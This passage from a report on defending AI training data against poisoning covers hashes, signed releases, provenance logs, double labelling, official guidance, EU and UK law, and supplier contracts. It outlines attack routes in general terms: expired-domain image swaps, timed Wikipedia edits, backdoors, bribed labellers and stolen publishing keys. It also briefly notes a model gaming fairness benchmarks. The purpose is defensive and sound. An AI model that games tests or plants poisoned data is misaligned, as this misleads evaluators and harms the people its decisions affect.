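Even with a hidden test, a buyer may get different software from what was tested. Developers need not submit a product they sell, according to NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*. Grother and colleagues advise owners of face-recognition systems to measure accuracy on their own images as well. Relying on one custodian can also mean delays. In 2025, NIST put its face and iris tests on hold for a system upgrade, Biometric Update reported in *NIST face, iris biometric tests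 on hold for system upgrade*. By March 2026, NIST's main test for comparing pairs of photographs had received more than 350 algorithms, according to Biometric Update.

Deng and colleagues found that training Qwen 2.5 on one BBQ question also raised its scores on four other fairness tests, whose questions it had not trained on. Keeping a set of similar questions secret would not have prevented this shortcut. To resist this kind of gaming, a custodian has to vary the tasks as well as hide them.

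Secrecy also does not protect against altered records, and it stops firms from looking for them. NIST takes most of the demographic details on trust from the agencies that supply its photographs. Its collection also depends on powers that no hiring intermediary has, since the photographs come from police, visa, immigration and border records. In 2019, Biometric Update reported criticism that NIST's datasets included vulnerable people who had not consented.

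### Checking one dataset against another

A second dataset from an independent source offers more protection against altered records, because an attacker would have to corrupt both in the same way. NIST's demographic study used four collections of photographs. Women had more false positives than men in all four, so a fault in one collection is unlikely to explain the difference. False negative results varied between collections. Rates were highest for Asian and American Indian people in police photographs, but generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean in border photographs. Grother and colleagues attribute this variation to image quality, since border officers take photographs quickly and in poor conditions.

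A disagreement between datasets is therefore a reason to investigate, though the cause will often be innocent. If the datasets are small, tampering may not even produce a clear disagreement. In the hiring example, chance alone gives the ratio a standard error of about 0.04, and the difference between two such datasets has a standard error of about 0.055. An attacker who moved one ratio by 0.04 would be hard to detect. Each dataset would need roughly 7,600 men and 7,600 women for a shift of that size to equal two standard errors of the difference. Firms that need shared data are unlikely to have that many applicants of their own.

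The second source must also be separate from the first. If the same broker supplied both datasets, or an attacker can reach both through the same account, the datasets may agree because they contain the same fault.

### Limiting what each contributor can change

A custodian could instead accept records only from organisations it has identified, and limit the share each can supply. NIST does something similar for software by refusing anonymous submissions and requiring developers to sign what they send. For data, a limit alone would do little in close cases. If ten employers each supplied 10% of the 2,000 applications, each would control 200 records, ten times as many as the attacker needed. A strict limit could also exclude the one large employer with enough disabled applicants for a test.

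Limits become more useful when the custodian compares contributors with one another. Suppose one employer supplied 100 of the 1,000 women's applications and made all 20 replacements among them. The model would normally select about 38 of those women but instead selects 58. The change was too small to distinguish from chance variation in the whole dataset, but it is about four standard errors for a group of 100. An attacker who spread the changes across several employers' records would be much harder to spot, but would need access to all those records.

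This comparison also produces false alarms, because some employers do attract stronger applicants. Before removing anything, the custodian would have to ask the employer for the original applications, which it can do only if it has recorded who supplied each one.

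## Checks, contracts and laws that secure the data supply chain

Filters and model scans miss many of the poisoning attacks researchers have tested on them, so a data buyer also depends on how carefully others make, store and deliver the data. Most of the controls are ordinary security measures, and each protects only part of the data supply chain.

### What a hash check catches

A cryptographic hash is a checksum that is very hard to match with altered data. As a toy example of a checksum, suppose a vendor sells five applications, each labelled 1 for "suitable" or 0 for "unsuitable". The checksum is the sum of each label multiplied by its position in the list, so the original labels 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 give 1 + 4 = 5.

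| What happened | Labels delivered | Hash the vendor published | Hash the buyer calculates | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tampering | 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 5 | 5 | Passes |
| An intruder changed the third label after publication | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 5 | 8 | Fails |
| A bribed labeller changed the third label before publication | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 8 | 8 | Passes |

The buyer receives the same poisoned labels in the last two cases, but the check catches only the change made after the vendor calculated the hash.

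It is easy to find different labels with the same toy hash. For example, the labels 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 also give 5. SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. It is designed to make it infeasible to construct a second file with the same number.

Checking each downloaded image against a hash recorded when the dataset was compiled blocks split-view poisoning, because the new owner of an expired domain can't supply a different image that matches the hash. This check doesn't work for a fresh web crawl, because nobody has hashed a trusted earlier version of each page.

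### Signed releases

An intruder who controls a vendor's website can replace the data and the published hash together. A digital signature guards against this. The vendor signs the hash with a secret key, and buyers use the matching public key to confirm who signed it. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance with the FBI and agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends that publishers sign the original data and that anyone who later changes it sign the new version.

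Signatures don't stop a dishonest broker, who can sign a poisoned file. They also fail if an intruder steals the key or gets into the system that signs releases. The attackers who altered LiteLLM, the software library involved in the Mercor breach, used its genuine publishing passwords. A signing key that was inaccessible from the release system could have exposed the malicious versions, but only to users who checked the signature.

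### Random and delayed snapshots

To counter edits timed to enter a Wikipedia snapshot, the NSA and its partners recommend copying pages in random order or pausing for review, much the same remedies that Carlini and colleagues recommend. If copying takes nearly a day, a false sentence added at the start would have to survive about half a day on average in random order, rather than the hour or less needed when the order is predictable. Neither measure removes a plausible falsehood that no volunteer notices.

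Most of the web has no such reviewers. For web crawls, the agencies suggest relying on consensus, for example by trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This would hinder an attacker who controls a few domains, but it would be less effective against a campaign that posts the same claim in comments on thousands of sites, because the repetition can look like consensus. It would also discard rare but accurate material.

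### Provenance logs and component lists

A provenance log records who supplied each item and who changed it. The agencies recommend a signed log that people can add to but not rewrite. Each new entry can include the hash of the previous one, so that altering an old entry breaks the links after it. If someone uses a stolen password to change 500 labels in the hiring data, the log shows which labels changed and which account changed them. It can't show that the original data was free of tampering, and a bribed labeller's entries look like normal work.

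A component list names the datasets, models and software in a product. A company that learns a dataset was poisoned can use the list to find every model trained on it, but the list doesn't detect the poisoning itself. The Australian Signals Directorate describes component lists for AI as still emerging. The hiring company, for example, could list its downloaded language model without knowing what text the model was trained on.

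The directorate also suggests reproducible builds, in which a developer releases a model's components and instructions, and the buyer assembles the model and checks its hash. This would expose weights that someone altered after training, but it would not detect poisoned training data, because rebuilding from the same data would reproduce the poisoned model. Few buyers could afford to repeat a large training run, and small numerical differences between machines can change the resulting file and therefore its hash.

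### Controls inside the supplier

Access controls limit who can change a dataset. Sherman mentions requiring two people to authorise access to valuable data, which makes one stolen password less useful. Labelling can also involve two people. Suppose 50 people each label 1,000 of the hiring company's 50,000 purchased applications, and one of them takes a bribe. If a randomly chosen colleague also labels each application, honest colleagues will label all 1,000 of the bribed labeller's applications.

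Honest labellers also disagree. If they differ on 10% of applications, a normal labeller has about 100 disagreements in 1,000 applications. One who deliberately flips 50 labels would have about 140, which is four standard deviations above normal. Flipping 20 would add only about 16, which is hard to distinguish from chance, but a third person could still correct many of those labels. Double labelling roughly doubles the cost, and it doesn't protect against poison in the applications' text or against a dishonest vendor.

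### Waiting, testing and keeping copies

A buyer can set new data aside for a while before using it. The malicious LiteLLM versions were available for about 40 minutes, so a company that waited a day before installing any new release would have avoided them. Waiting helps much less with datasets, because problems can take years to surface. Nobody publicly reported the illegal images in LAION-5B for 21 months.

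Separation also makes testing easier. The hiring company could train one model without the broker's applications and another with them, then compare the two. The first would serve as the "before" model that the better detection methods require, except for detecting poison that was already in the downloaded model.

Keeping old copies of data makes recovery possible, though it doesn't close any entry route. If the broker's data turns out to be poisoned, the company can remove it and retrain from the last trusted version. At least one copy should be offline, where an intruder with the company's passwords can't change it. Keeping old copies conflicts with privacy rules that require companies to delete personal data, including the EU's rule on sensitive data used to correct bias. A company that downloaded a pretrained model usually has no copy of the pretraining data, so it would have to replace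 the model if that data was poisoned.

### What official guidance asks of buyers

The NSA and its partners ask buyers to inspect third-party data before storing it, digitally sign it on arrival and verify the database before each training run. If that verification fails, the buyer should stop the training and audit the database. The agencies also suggest requiring suppliers to certify that they know of nothing compromised in their data or models. A supplier could honestly certify this without ever having checked for poisoned data. The agencies also suggest that suppliers provide test results for their filters, which would give buyers more information.

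Some of the advice is already out of date. The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but experiments by Souly and colleagues, published five months later, showed that this gives little protection against backdoors. The agencies also treat gradual changes in a model's performance as a sign of data drift and abrupt changes as a sign of attack. This test may catch a crude attack on accuracy, but not a backdoor.

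The agencies' most cautious advice is that organisations without the resources to vet web-crawled data shouldn't use it until there are better systems for establishing trust. Few small firms could follow this strictly, because almost every language model they might download was trained on such data.

The Australian Signals Directorate puts more emphasis on choosing and managing suppliers. It advises buyers to identify their suppliers and subcontractors, put security requirements into contracts and agree who is responsible for what. In its view, preventing data risks is often more effective than detecting them.

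NIST's 2025 taxonomy is mainly a reference work that classifies attacks by the attacker's aims, access and knowledge. The Australian guidance uses the taxonomy's codes to label risks. For data from the web, NIST recommends that publishers provide hashes and downloaders check them. It also warns that poisoned data may be difficult to find in a very large dataset.

Sherman argues that companies should first apply the security standards they already have, such as encryption and access controls, and then add measures for the risks those standards don't cover, including poisoned training data and backdoors. Buyers should also adopt a "Know Your Supplier" approach, borrowed from the checks that banks make on customers, to find out who owns a supplier, who could put pressure on it and how well it protects its data.

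This is a sensible order of work, though the division isn't as clear as Sherman suggests. Ordinary hashes block one of the best-documented poisoning attacks, and ordinary access controls make it harder for an intruder to alter a vendor's files. Sherman recommends filtering for data that was bad from the start, but filters can miss subtle poison completely, so the checks on suppliers matter more.

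### What companies report about their own practice

The Australian Signals Directorate cites 2025 research in which about 25% of organisations had been victims of AI data poisoning. It doesn't name the survey or explain how the organisations knew. The figure is hard to reconcile with the fact that no one has publicly confirmed a case of serious damage to a commercial model. Respondents may have counted accidental errors, false web pages that a chatbot found by searching, or attacks that never affected a model. The directorate also says the joint guidance confirmed that attackers are already poisoning training data, but that guidance describes the threat in general terms and documents no attacks.

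The most detailed evidence on practice comes from finance. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024) draws on 42 interviews from late 2023 with financial companies, trade associations, consultants and technology suppliers. Most representatives of financial institutions said that successful attacks involving AI had mainly relied on deceiving people, for example by impersonating a customer or an executive.

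Several institutions were building an inventory of where their data came from and how it moved through the company, usually under one senior manager. Many interviewees said that some of their AI came from their vendors' own vendors, which Treasury found made data flows harder to follow. Treasury also warned that companies may have treated training and test data as low-risk in the past and protected it less carefully.

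Treasury suggested questions for vendors, such as whether they rely on other companies for data or models. It also suggested asking vendors to report changes to AI products and describe how they manage data over time. The answers would help a buyer map the supply chain. But Treasury did not suggest asking for hashes, original files or a log of changes, which the buyer would need to check whether someone had tampered with the data.

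*Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* (Jensen and Laxton, 2024) summarised 103 comment letters to Treasury from financial firms, consumer groups, technology companies and others. Some respondents said that financial firms may find it harder to enforce security standards once data leaves them for AI training or processing. Others pointed out that vendors may refuse to share proprietary data that a customer needs to check a model. Small firms may also lack the bargaining power to change a vendor's contract.

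The respondents disagreed about the remedy. Several wanted short disclosures like nutrition labels, and others proposed that regulators certify AI products. One objected that licensing could leave the market with even fewer suppliers. The letters are evidence of what worries people in the industry, but they can't be used to estimate how common any problem is, because the writers chose to respond and many had a stake in the rules.

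In February 2026, Treasury began releasing AI resources for financial firms, which Grant Thornton describes as including a document on "data nutrition labeling" for judging data quality. The main framework has 230 control objectives, according to American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*. The framework is voluntary, but ZwillGen expects it to influence contract negotiations and supplier oversight (*U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services*, 2026). It remains unclear how many firms demand signed data or change logs.

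### The EU's duty to guard against poisoning

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act explicitly covers data poisoning. Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, must take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data. The same duty covers tampering with pretrained components. The law doesn't require any particular method, so a provider could use hashes, supplier checks, filters or a combination.

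The EU postponed this duty along with other high-risk rules, so for hiring software it starts on 2 December 2027. The European Parliament voted for the delay on 16 June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions (*Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). The Council gave final approval on 29 June, according to Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026), which lists the same start date for credit scoring. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* noted that the original proposal changed when the security duties start but not what they require, and Orrick lists no change to the poisoning duty in the final law.

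Orrick explains that a system already on the market before the start date is also exempt unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A vendor could therefore sell hiring software in November 2027, leave it largely unchanged and never come under the duty. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

Article 15's wording on poisoning covers training data but doesn't mention test data, so a provider could meet the poisoning duty for its training data and still rely on corrupted test data. If someone altered a shared dataset for bias testing, the more relevant rule would be Article 10, which requires training, validation and test data to be suitable and as free of errors as possible, whether or not anyone attacked it.

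The Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and third parties that supply components or services for it. The agreement must give the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply. If a dataset counts as a component, this could strengthen a small company's position against a data vendor. Suppliers of free and open-source components are generally exempt, so the rule would do little for a company that downloads an open dataset.

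### UK law

The UK has no equivalent duty that mentions data poisoning. Its Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services, such as energy and transport, and some digital services to manage security risks. In November 2025 the government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to extend these rules to data centres, companies that manage other firms' IT, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. A typical data broker or labelling contractor would be covered only if a regulator designated it as critical.

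The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to impair the reliability of computer data through an unauthorised act. This covers an intruder who changes a vendor's labels, but probably not someone who buys an expired domain and puts new pictures on it, since the owner of a site is normally allowed to change it.

The UK and EU versions of the GDPR are broader than the US breach notice laws discussed earlier because they treat unlawful alteration of personal data as a breach, as well as theft or loss. If an intruder changed applicants' labels, the organisation responsible for the data would normally have to tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the change was unlikely to put anyone at risk. A vendor handling the data for that organisation would have to notify the organisation without undue delay. These duties don't cover datasets without personal data, and they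 don't help if the tampering goes unnoticed.

### What a supplier contract can add

A contract can require protections that the law doesn't. The hiring company could ask its data broker for the following terms.

| Term | What the buyer gains | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warranty that the data contains no known poison | A claim if the broker knew of a problem | A broker that never checked can sign it honestly |
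| Warranty that the broker followed agreed procedures | A claim over missing logs or skipped checks | The buyer may recover little without proof that the failure caused a loss |
| Right to audit | Access to original files, change logs and labelling records | Subcontractors, unless the term covers them too |
| Notice of incidents | A chance to stop training before using altered data | Tampering that the broker hasn't discovered |
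| Liability for losses | Money towards retraining and legal claims | Losses above the contract's limit, or a broker that can't pay |

A notice term that promises to report only data leaks would not cover an intruder who changed labels, or a stolen password that allowed changes. The Mercor breach shows why a buyer would want to hear about a stolen password at once, before anyone knows what the thief did with it.

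An audit right is also of little use if the broker keeps no originals. The contract should therefore require the broker to keep its files and logs for a specified period, at least as long as the buyer expects to use the model.

### Who pays when nobody can trace the poison

Suppose the hiring company discovers a backdoor that could have come from the downloaded model, the university's dataset, the broker's applications or the company's own records. If each source is equally likely, the chance that the broker was responsible is 25%. In an English civil court, the company would normally have to show that the broker more likely than not caused the loss, so its claim would fail. Claims against the other suppliers would fail for the same reason, and the company would bear the whole loss.

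English courts have relaxed this rule for some workers with an asbestos-related cancer who couldn't prove which employer's asbestos had caused it. But all the employers in those cases had wrongly exposed the workers to asbestos, whereas here perhaps only one supplier did anything wrong. Testing whether a model was trained on particular data wouldn't settle the matter, because an attacker can manipulate such tests to frame an honest supplier.

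Even a supplier that is clearly at fault may not pay much. Ignoring legal costs, the buyer's expected recovery is

expected recovery = q × min(L, C)

where q is the chance of proving that the supplier caused the loss, L is the loss and C is the contract's limit on liability. Suppose the company paid £50,000 for the applications, the contract limits liability to that price, and retraining the model and reviewing past decisions costs £600,000. With a 25% chance of proof, the expected recovery is £12,500. Perfect records would raise it only to £50,000, so the company would have to negotiate a higher limit as well.

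A job applicant rejected because of the model would usually bring a discrimination claim against the employer, and laws against indirect discrimination don't require proof of intent. The employer could lose that case and still be unable to recover its losses from whoever supplied the bad data. Similarly, the U.S. Department of the Treasury notes that financial institutions remain responsible for the integrity of work that third parties do for them.

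The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, lets courts presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Someone injured by a poisoned medical system might therefore win compensation from its maker without finding out who poisoned it. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of personal files, but not a missed job opportunity or a company's costs for retraining a model.

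A contract can settle in advance who bears the loss when poisoned data can't be traced to its source. For example, the broker could agree to pay a share of the loss unless it can produce the original files and a complete change log for what it sold. This would give the broker a reason to keep good records, and the company wouldn't have to prove where the poison came from. A broker might charge more for accepting that risk, and a large one could refuse. For open datasets there is usually nobody to negotiate with, because they come free under licences that exclude liability.
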